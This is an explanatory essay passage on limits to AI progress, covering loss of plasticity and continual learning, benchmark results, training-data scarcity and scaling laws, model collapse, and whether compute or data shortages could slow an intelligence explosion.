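Here, too, a little deliberate forgetting helped. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the procedure replaced only about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512, which was enough to remove the loss of learning ability completely. The ant kept improving to the end when the procedure was combined with slight weight decay. Weight decay alone also kept the image networks learning over at least 5,000 pairs.

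These experiments show that neural networks do not have to lose the ability to learn. But Dohare and colleagues never retested the networks on old pairs of images, so the experiments do not show that a network can learn thousands of things and remember them. The networks were also small. A study this thorough takes thousands of times as much computing power as training one network, and a single training run for a large language model already costs millions of dollars. Researchers therefore do not yet know how soon a language model would start to lose its ability to learn.

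Later work has looked for the reason networks lose the ability to learn. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives evidence that linear networks keep this ability, even when they have many layers. But linear networks can represent only simple relationships, so a designer has to balance the ability to keep learning against the ability to learn complicated things. Researchers have not settled on one explanation, and *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites separate papers on dormant units and on the mathematical shape of the network's error.

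### What released models use instead

Companies get around fixed weights mainly by giving the model more to read. A long context window can hold a whole session's work, which produces a kind of learning. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Patel describes writing essays with a model whose first suggestions are all bad. After he rewrites a few paragraphs, it begins to make good ones, but the improvement disappears when the session ends.

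Context also takes up a lot of memory. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel says that Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights, needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token in its context. A million tokens would need 320 gigabytes, more than twice what the weights take up. An hour of video comes to about a million tokens, so eight hours would need around 2.6 terabytes. Newer designs save memory by compressing the context or skipping parts of it.

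When the context fills up, a program can have the model write a summary and continue from it. The model may also keep notes between sessions or search a store of old records. All of these methods lose some information. Patel found that the coding assistant Claude Code often undid an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

Developers retrain a model to change its weights. Dohare and colleagues say that developers usually add a lot of new data by discarding the old network and training another from scratch on the old and new data together. This is replay on the largest scale, and it avoids forgetting but is very expensive. Retraining also requires people. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* reports on a 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, who describe experts collecting data, designing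 the training and rebuilding models that fail in new situations.

One exception is the model behind Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and keeps learning from which suggestions people accept. But it handles over 400 million requests a day and learns the same narrow skill from all of them. Patel points out that one user or one company supplies far too little data for the model to learn anything specific to them this way.

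Researchers are also trying test-time training, in which a model keeps adjusting some of its weights while it reads. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) has the model continue its pretraining on the text in front of it. The developers rehearse this procedure during the original training so that the model starts with weights that a little reading will improve. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) has the model store what it reads in "fast weights", which it then uses for later parts of the same text. These methods mainly aim to make long contexts less computationally demanding. A model that can absorb a long document may still be unable to build up skills over months of different jobs.

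### Scores for memory and for new weights

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether leading models improve with experience. In one of its six tasks, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. A good learner works out what the labels mean early and then needs fewer searches for each answer. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

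A strong model might do well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues also ran each system with no memory of earlier questions. They then calculated its gain:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (highest possible score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the six tasks.

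| What the system keeps | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, in its context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| One long conversation, summarised as it grows (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Extracted memories that it searches (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Everything, in its context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
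| A "playbook" of lessons (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Even the best system made only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Many systems stuck with early mistakes after feedback had exposed them. In a task about disease outbreaks, even the top-ranked system learned almost nothing.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in context beats systems built to manage memory. Their results clearly support this for the playbook and for GPT-5.4's notes, but much less clearly for Mem0, whose gain was the same as that of plain context with the same model. The tasks also suit plain context because each has only tens of questions, 90 at most, whereas a real job might go on for years. The models date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes the weights.

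*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) used the same test to compare keeping notes with changing weights. In each puzzle, the solver had to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid of coloured squares. A system met 25 kinds of puzzle over 200 rounds, and each kind appeared eight times, with a fresh grid each time. The penalty was one point for each example the system asked for and each wrong answer, and 16 points if it failed altogether.

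Lenton and colleagues then stopped all learning and gave two final tests, one with new puzzles of the same 25 kinds and one with puzzles of 100 kinds the system had never encountered. The table shows the share of its points that each system saved compared with a version that had kept nothing. Qwen3.5-9B is a small model, and GLM-5.3 Flash is a stronger one.

| What the system keeps | Model | Saved on familiar kinds | Saved on new kinds |
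|---|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | GLM-5.3 Flash | 12% | 0% |
| Notes written with expert guidance | GLM-5.3 Flash | 74% | 7% |
| A working program for each kind of puzzle | GLM-5.3 Flash | 81% | 5% |
| A working program for each kind of puzzle | Qwen3.5-9B | 65% | 3% |
| Changed weights | Qwen3.5-9B | 57% | 29% |

With good guidance, notes worked very well for puzzles that came up again. On new kinds of puzzle, the savings of 7%, 5% and 3% were too small to distinguish from zero. Only changing the weights made a model clearly better at something it had not seen before.

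However, Qwen3.5-9B learned by imitating GLM-5.3 Flash, which had access to the expert guidance, so some of the 29% came from having a better teacher. The teacher's notes did not bring a similar gain on new puzzles, which suggests that how the lessons were stored also mattered. Lenton and colleagues tried to train the small model by trial and error, or by having it learn from its own better-informed answers, but neither method worked. The two final tests also did not measure whether the new training damaged the model's other skills.

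### The dispute over learning on the job

Patel argued in 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a main obstacle to AI that could do whole jobs. He wrote that people are useful largely because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. He compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners, each of whom makes one attempt and leaves notes on what went wrong for the next. However good the notes become, no beginner will play well on the first try. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any office work.

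Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that this was a serious problem. People at Anthropic were more optimistic. Transformer reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that the problem would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

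Patel himself sets out the case for doing without continual learning. New employees often take six months to become useful, and if a context window could hold those six months of experience, the model would not need to change its weights. Its original training may be extremely wasteful, but the developer pays for that once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Models have also been taking on longer and harder projects with their weights fixed.

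Patel replies that context cannot grow forever, and that people learn by compressing experience into intuition, which also helps them generalise. He proposes that models do something similar through self-distillation. For example, after a week at a firm, a model with the week in its context might give the right next step a 90% chance, while the same model without that context gives it 20%. Training then adjusts the weights until the model without the context nearly matches the predictions of the one with it. The developer can then delete the week's records, and the model keeps what it learned. Patel also suggests, much more speculatively, that a model could "dream" by building simulations of its workplace and practising in them.

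The saxophone comparison is too pessimistic about work that people can write down. A saved program is a kind of note, and saved programs worked very well on familiar problems in the puzzle tests. But the evidence from 2026 supports Patel's view of skills that have to carry over to new problems. That evidence comes from tests with small models and a stronger teacher, and self-distillation, the method he prefers, has not yet been shown to work outside his example. In August 2026 he still described continual learning as a future development.

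Frequent retraining is a better answer to Patel than longer notes because it changes the weights, and developers can protect old skills by including old data. Forgetting therefore does not limit what successive models can learn, but it makes learning expensive and uneven, since lessons from this month's work can be added to the weights only if somebody collects them for a later round of training.

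If continual learning worked, it could create a feedback loop in which a better model attracts more users, learns more from their work, and improves again. Patel wrote in 2025 that a model that pooled what its copies learned in every kind of job might quickly become superintelligent without any new algorithms. In a later essay quoted on Dwarkesh Podcast, he no longer expected runaway gains for the first company to achieve continual learning. He thought early versions of it would appear within about a year, but matching human learning might take another five to ten years of gradual progress.

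## Whether there is enough data to learn from

Developers need data every time they retrain a model. Until now, they have mostly trained each generation of language models on more text than the last, but people have written a limited amount.

### What more data buys

During pretraining, a model's error is measured by its loss. For each token in a text, the program calculates minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token before seeing it. The loss is the average of these numbers. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

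Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion weights. One formula described the results:

loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^*α* + *B* ÷ *D*^*β*

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The next term is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and the last, the data term, is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

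Hoffmann and colleagues put *α* at 0.34 and *β* at 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the calculation in *Chinchilla Scaling*, using 240 results they reconstructed from the colours of the dots in a published chart. They got 0.35 for *α* and 0.37 for *β*. The first team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the printed formula fit even worse.

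Halving the data term takes 2^(1/*β*) times as much data, which is about 12 times as much if *β* is 0.28 and between six and seven times if it is 0.37. Cutting the term to a quarter takes about 140 or 44 times as much, respectively. The table gives the data term for three amounts of text, using the unrounded figures.

| Training tokens | Data term, 2022 fit | Data term, 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.142 | 0.075 |
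| 15 trillion | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| 300 trillion | 0.031 | 0.011 |

On the 2024 fit, going from 15 trillion tokens to 300 trillion lowers the loss by only 0.021, while *E* alone is 1.82. These rows are extrapolations far beyond the 500 billion tokens in the experiments. Loss is also a poor measure of capability. Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the last word of a common phrase, so a tiny fall in the average could come from a large improvement on the few tokens that require real understanding, but we can't tell from the formula whether it does.

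Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by building a model called Chinchilla. It used the same training compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had 70 billion weights instead of 280 billion and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. They concluded that the best use of extra compute is to increase weights and data in equal proportion. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. A developer with a hundred times as much compute should therefore use about ten times as much data, which is why demand for text has grown so fast.

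### The stock of human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later revised with figures for 2024) estimates how much text people have put on the public web. Google's index contains about 250 billion pages. With an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token, that makes around 440 trillion tokens. The paper's full calculation, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

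Much of this text is useless for training. Villalobos and colleagues think developers can use 10% to 40% of it after removing duplicates. But a model can go through the same text several times. Experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that repeated passes through a dataset could be worth at most 3 to 15 times as much as a single pass. Each further pass adds less, so Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper figure to 5. After both adjustments, they put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens.

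Training sets had been growing about 2.4 times a year, and the largest had reached 10 to 15 trillion tokens by 2024. The web's text was growing by no more than about 10% a year. If both trends continued, a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. Developers might reach that point a year sooner if they "overtrained", which means training a smaller model on more text so that it costs less to run.

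Even a large error in the estimated stock of data would not change this date much. When demand grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, a stock ten times as large lasts only 2.6 years longer.

By the autumn of 2026, published figures were well short of the limit. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes training on 45 trillion tokens, or 15% of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. About an eighth of those tokens came from material that includes images. If datasets had grown 2.4 times a year from the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024, they would have reached 86 trillion by 2026, so this model is behind the trend. But it isn't DeepSeek's largest, and several leading developers don't publish the size of their training data. A dataset that grew 2.4 times a year from 45 trillion tokens in autumn 2026 would reach 300 trillion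 around the end of 2028.

Paying people to write more text would not help much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social networks contain far more text, perhaps two quadrillion tokens, but using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would gravely violate privacy. They estimate that pictures and video would not prevent a shortage either.

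### How little a person needs

People learn language from far less data than AI models do. A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 100 million by the age of 14. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens come to about 12 trillion words, which is 120,000 times as many. Transformer makes a similar comparison for driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed to train its self-driving cars.

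These comparisons somewhat overstate how efficiently people learn. The teenager has already spent well over a decade learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. A child also sees and handles the things that words describe, and a large model more or less learns tax law, organic chemistry and forty languages, which a child does not. Even so, a 120,000-fold gap leaves a lot of room to improve sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

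Improving sample efficiency has the same effect as finding more text. If a new method needed a tenth of the data, 300 trillion tokens would be as useful as 3,000 trillion are now. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Some of this comes from using data better, but they don't know how much.

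### Models that learn from their own output

The cheapest way to get more text is to have models write it. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's systems were producing about 100 billion words a day in 2024. At that rate, they would produce 36.5 trillion words a year, about three times as many as in Llama 3's training set.

In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues warned of "model collapse", in which models get worse when each generation trains on text written by the previous generation. Models lose rare things first. Suppose a phrase occurs in one in 1,000 passages, and each generation trains on 1,000 passages by its predecessor. The first sample has a 37% chance of not containing the phrase, and a model that has never seen it is unlikely to write it. By the tenth generation, there is about an 84% chance that the phrase has vanished.

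Errors also build up. Suppose a simple model estimates only the average height of a population from 1,000 measurements. It then generates 1,000 artificial measurements around its estimate, and the next model learns from those. If each model is trained only on the newest batch, every generation adds a new random error to the ones it inherits, so after *k* generations the expected squared error is *k* times that of the first model.

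If each model instead trains on the real measurements and all the invented ones together, the newest batch is only 1/*k* of the data. Its error is diluted accordingly, and the squared error grows like this:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²

This sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, however many terms it has. The limit appears in the title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024).

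| Generation | Squared error, newest data only | Squared error, all data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports the same contrast in experiments with models of several sizes and designs. Models got worse when synthetic data replaced the real data, but avoided collapse when synthetic data was added to it. Developers have no reason to discard their human text, so the worst form of collapse is easy to avoid. Filtering is a weaker remedy. In *No Model Required* (2026), the best filter slowed but did not stop the decline of a small Llama model fine-tuned on its own output for six generations.

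But the right-hand column never falls below 1. Keeping the real measurements stops the model from getting much worse, but after 100 generations it still describes people's heights slightly less accurately than it did at the start, because nobody has measured anyone new. The computer scientist Hector Zenil has argued formally that if a model trains more and more on its own output, with less and less information from outside, it loses variety and drifts away from the truth.

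DeepSeek's engineers remove poor machine translations and text written by weaker models from the pretraining data, because such text mostly rewords what the data already contain and may do harm in a long training run.

### Tasks with answers a program can check

Zenil's conclusion does not apply when something outside the model checks its output. AlphaZero learned chess by playing only against itself, and Transformer says it mastered the game in four hours. The rules of chess provided the outside check by determining who won each game. Those results were new information, and AlphaZero could get as many as its computing time allowed.

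Developers use checking in a similar way for mathematics and code. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on only 5% of attempts. If it makes 20 independent attempts at each of 1,000 such problems, it will solve about 640 of them at least once. A program checks the attempts and discards the wrong ones. The developer then trains the next model on only the correct attempts, because training on all 20,000 would mostly teach it to repeat mistakes.

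This works in practice. DeepSeek says it made no changes to its training algorithms after pretraining, and that "essentially all of the observed gains" from that stage came from larger, more varied and easier-to-check sets of artificial tasks. This is the company's account of its own model. But its engineers filter AI-written prose out of pretraining while relying heavily on AI-written tasks afterwards, which suggests that AI-written material is useful for training when it can be checked.

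In their revised paper, Villalobos and colleagues doubted that the method would extend to subjects where answers are hard to verify. No program can reliably score a legal strategy or a choice of research topic, so developers buy human expertise for these tasks. Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) mentions a reported OpenAI project that paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

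Companies also buy reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces or games where a model can act and receive a score. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds them for leading developers, told Transformer that the supply of experts is the main limit. He says that if a company tries to go faster than its experts can, "you'll just produce slop". One of his projects trains models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and it needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, of whom there are a limited number to hire.

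### Data during an intelligence explosion

Forethought's analysis, published in September 2026, asks whether shortages like these could prevent AI research from accelerating once AI does most of it. It divides the problem into three parts:

- **Quantity** means more of the same, such as more encyclopedia articles or more coding tasks of the same difficulty.
- **Quality** means better examples of a skill that the data already cover, such as an expert's worked solution in place of a student's.
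- **Coverage** means examples of skills that are missing from the data, such as how to operate the machines in a particular factory.

Forethought expects the amount of data to matter least. Forecasts of a software-driven explosion assume that researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute and data, so the amount of data does not have to grow. Finding these methods takes many experiments, but researchers can reuse the same data in each one.

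Data quality is a more serious problem. Developers have improved their data by filtering out bad text, paying experts and turning existing software into training tasks. All of these methods rely on skill that people already have. Once AI is better than the best people, its developers reach what Forethought calls the "human-quality ceiling", and the AI has to create better examples than any that exist. It could do this by thinking for a long time about each example, or by setting problems that are easier to check than to solve. Both use a lot of computing power.

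Part of what economists have measured as better algorithms may really be better data. If so, some past progress came from a supply of human skill that will run out, and forecasts that project it forward are too optimistic. Forethought concedes this but adds that data in some fields are already close to the ceiling. If progress in those fields has not slowed, the effect on forecasts is probably small.

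The coverage problem arises from AI's own discoveries. Today's models learned current machine learning methods from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs. If an AI invents a new kind of network, no such material will exist for it. The AI could write a paper and add it to the next model's training data, but a model that needs thousands of examples will learn little from one paper. Someone would have to generate a large and varied collection of explanations, exercises and code. Forethought calls this extra work a "paradigm tax". AI could avoid it by sticking to familiar methods, but would miss better ones. The extra work would become unnecessary once AI could learn a new idea from as few examples as a person needs.

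Forethought concludes that these problems would slow an explosion but not stop it, because they would slow every step by about the same proportion. In the earlier growth example with *r* at 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last, and the whole series takes 58 months. If a shortage of good data made every doubling take 50% longer, the series would take 87 months, but each doubling would still be shorter than the one before.

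The argument fails if the handicap grows. In the same example, an increase of more than about 26% from each doubling to the next would cancel the acceleration. That could happen if the best work became harder to check as it moved further beyond what people could judge. The handicap could also shrink, since better AI should be better at making data. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant handicap but doesn't measure it. Its estimate that the delay would probably be no more than a factor of two is also a judgement.

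Some improvements in method work well only when developers train with more compute and more data. If progress would be half as fast without that growth, *r* would also halve, so an *r* of 1.5 would become 0.75, which is too low for acceleration. In a larger concession, Forethought agrees that this "could very plausibly block" an explosion, but counts it as a shortage of compute, a classification that hardly matters to whether an explosion will happen.

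### The data nobody has recorded

Two months earlier, in July 2026, Tom Reed, formerly of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in Transformer that the delay would be longer. He expects a lack of data to hold back AI research before any explosion begins, because research requires many skills that people have never written down, such as choosing promising experiments, co-ordinating dozens of projects and running an enormous computing cluster. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining each action aloud. He thinks that gathering enough recordings would take months, that the first attempt to train on them would fail, and that many such delays would add several years to the process.

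Forethought mostly accepts this. It finds it plausible that missing data will delay the automation of AI research, since there is plenty of code to train on but much less material showing good research judgement. If reinforcement learning on some tasks continues to bring little improvement on others, developers may need separate data for most parts of the job. The title's claim that data won't prevent an explosion therefore applies only after AI has roughly matched human researchers, while Reed's argument is mainly about how long AI will take to reach that point.

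Forethought expects automated researchers to invent a learning method that needs as little data as a person does. Reed is more doubtful, because he thinks that fundamentally new methods are "precisely the kind of thing" that even a very good automated researcher will be worse at. If he is right, AI would be weakest at the research needed to solve its data problem. Forethought replies that AI companies could search through many approaches at once and would have a strong incentive to do so. We can't tell from either argument how many years the search would take, even with millions of automated researchers.

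A learning method discovered in a data centre would also have to work outside it. Sceptics point out that trained networks often do badly on unfamiliar tasks. Forethought answers that a learning method can transfer even when the skills it produces do not. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training procedure works for both games. Human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet they can learn string theory. This is a good reason to doubt that a method developed on digital tasks must fail elsewhere, but the method would still need some data from each new job.

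Forethought thinks such data would be quick to collect. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share knowledge that gives them an advantage over competitors, but an AI company could pay them well or promise to use the data only in a private version of the model. Forethought guesses that AI would automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

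The figure of a year holds only if AI can learn from recordings as well as people do. McIntyre says that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods. Patel expects developers to need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert examples in every field. Transformer also cites Narayanan and Kapoor on self-driving cars, which have taken decades to develop, although their developers used a cycle of practice and improvement similar to AlphaZero's. A car has to practise on roads with other people on them, whereas a chess program can lose a million games without harming anyone, so safety limits how fast car developers can collect experience. Safety limits AI research much less in this way.

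## Whether computing power or remaining human work holds growth back

Millions of AI researchers would need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. A fixed supply of chips might therefore limit the pace of research, no matter how many researchers it could run. Any work that still depended on people might also limit that pace.

### Where the computing power goes

AI research uses computing power in three ways. The first is training the final weights of a model for release. The second is running experiments, meaning all other training runs and tests, such as training small models to compare two methods. The third is running AI systems that do research, if a company has them. Ord models the amount of labour these systems do as the compute devoted to it multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

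Experiments seem to take the largest share of AI companies' research compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute companies use to run AI researchers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, experiments need a lot of compute partly because researchers have to check that a method still works in larger models.

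### How fast the supply can grow

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a 2024 estimate that the compute used to train leading models grows four to five times a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. If both rates lasted five years, the largest training run would grow about 1,800-fold and the stock of chips about 390-fold, so the largest run would use nearly five times as big a share of the world's chips as before. That share can't keep rising forever, so training compute must eventually grow no faster than the supply of chips.

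The supply of computing power depends on slow construction projects. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the power needs of Colossus, then the largest known AI supercomputer, at about 300 megawatts. By September 2026, Colossus 2 topped Epoch AI's ranking of AI data centres at about 946 megawatts. The next tenfold step from the original Colossus may require over a million chips and more than a gigawatt. Epoch AI gives a build time of two years for a 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, and four to five years for Meta's planned Hyperion cluster. A major upgrade of a chip factory takes about two years.

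Besides a processor, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory chips) and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, memory and packaging, not processors, were the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025.

Steady growth in the stock of chips can't by itself make progress accelerate, but it can keep progress from dying out. In the earlier growth example with *r* at 0.7, each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.35 times as long as the last because the stock of chips is fixed. If the stock instead doubles every seven months, it grows 1.35-fold in three months. Once software efficiency takes three months to double, the new chips exactly offset the slowdown, and growth stays exponential at that rate. This assumes that AI does all the research and that companies can keep buying chips at the same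 pace.

### A million researchers and one computer

Suppose one researcher has one computer, and 999,999 equally good researchers join. None of them sleeps, and they all have to share the computer. They can plan better experiments, write faster code and stop unpromising tests early, but they can't run a million times as many tests.

How much progress they make depends on how well thinking can replace computing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written *σ*. If labour became 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs would raise its ratio of compute to labour by *σ*%. When *σ* is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. They are complements when *σ* is below 1, and the scarcer one then caps output.

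A standard formula gives the output of research when both inputs matter equally at the start:

output = (½ × *K*^*ρ* + ½ × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

*K* is the amount of compute and *L* the amount of labour, each relative to its starting level. When *σ* = 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. *K* is 1 throughout the table.

| *σ* | Output with a million researchers | Output with unlimited researchers |
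|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 250,500 | no limit |

Small differences in *σ* matter a great deal just below 1. At 0.67, the extra researchers speed up progress fourfold, and adding more makes no further difference. At 0.91, they speed it up more than a hundredfold, and more researchers would still help.

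### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure *σ* in AI research. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, and wages from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites. They priced compute at the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using.

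Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If thinking and computing are good substitutes, a company should buy much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to the data:

ln(compute ÷ employees) = constant + *σ* × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The slope, *σ*, was 2.58, so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes. If they are, a fixed stock of computers would not necessarily prevent an explosion.

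A second model replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements, so more researchers would bring no extra progress without more large experiments.

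The reversal happens because compute got much cheaper relative to wages over the period, while experiments at the frontier got more expensive. If compute halves in price but the largest models need ten times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Companies moved their spending from wages towards compute, which suggests that compute can replace workers if we look at its falling price, but that companies can't do without it if we look at the rising cost of frontier experiments.

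Whitfill and Wu show that if *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor, is below 1 and the stock of research compute is fixed, AI researchers could set off an intelligence explosion only if a constant number of human researchers could have done so too. They find it fairly implausible that human researchers could have.

The second model explains 98% of the variation in its data, but this close fit is weak evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The second model then uses training compute to help explain research compute per employee. Almost the same quantity therefore appears on both sides of the equation, which makes a close fit nearly automatic. Once the model accounts for training compute, only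 headcount is left for prices to explain.

The one-third ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research compute on experiments in the same year. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of training. A wrong ratio wouldn't change either estimate of *σ* if the ratio stayed constant over time, but Whitfill and Wu warn that a changing ratio could make the second estimate badly wrong.

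The finding that compute and labour are substitutes isn't secure either. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, the first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. Both also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls their 2025 findings inconclusive, and I think that is right.

### Whether research needs experiments at full size

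Some methods look good in small AI models but fail in large ones, which is the main reason to believe the second model. Forethought argued against this kind of bottleneck a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper came out.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from an estimate that sceptics had taken from American factories, where *σ* for labour and equipment is about 0.7. If the same figure held for AI research, unlimited superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast. Estimates from elsewhere in the economy imply ceilings of between 2 and 100 times. Forethought thinks any ceiling below ten times is implausible, because so many researchers could improve every part of the process at once, and AI research offers much more to improve than a washing-machine factory does.

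The factory estimates also come from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment varied by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude, and the formula may not hold for changes that large. The estimates also don't cover workers who get smarter. Forethought mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best instead of its median, and their median answer was a factor of six. A survey of eight people proves little, but its question is more relevant to AI research than factory data are.

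Forethought also uses Eth and Davidson's point that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the number of experiments could grow along with research labour on fixed hardware. The point is weaker if researchers have to test on frontier models, because a company that uses all the computing power it saves to train a more capable model can still do only the same number of full-size runs.

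Forethought replies that the world's capacity for full-size experiments has already shrunk, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute for a decade. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed down, but it hasn't. This counts against the extreme result that labour can't replace full-size experiments at all. But the number of researchers grew quickly over the same decade, and their extra work may have hidden part of the shortage. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might also run out of ways to learn from smaller tests.

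DeepSeek is some further evidence that thinking can replace computing power. Epoch AI cites it as a company that had less compute than the leaders but many talented researchers, who came up with important new methods. Leading companies may avoid risky ideas because a failed training run costs them more.

Forethought estimates that *σ* is between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would barely slow the early stages of an explosion but could stop it after software had improved by a few factors of ten. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. It calls these guesses very tentative.

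### Steps that more chips can't shorten

Each step of a training run starts from the weights that the previous step produced. With more chips, a company can run more experiments side by side, but each experiment still has to go through its steps in order. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that growth models leave this out. In most of them, research can go arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of design, building and testing.

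Trammell therefore adds another input, the tools that let many researchers work usefully at the same time, such as faster chips, accurate simulators and software that co-ordinates teams of AI agents. If these tools improve as quickly as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts still hold. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may still happen but takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

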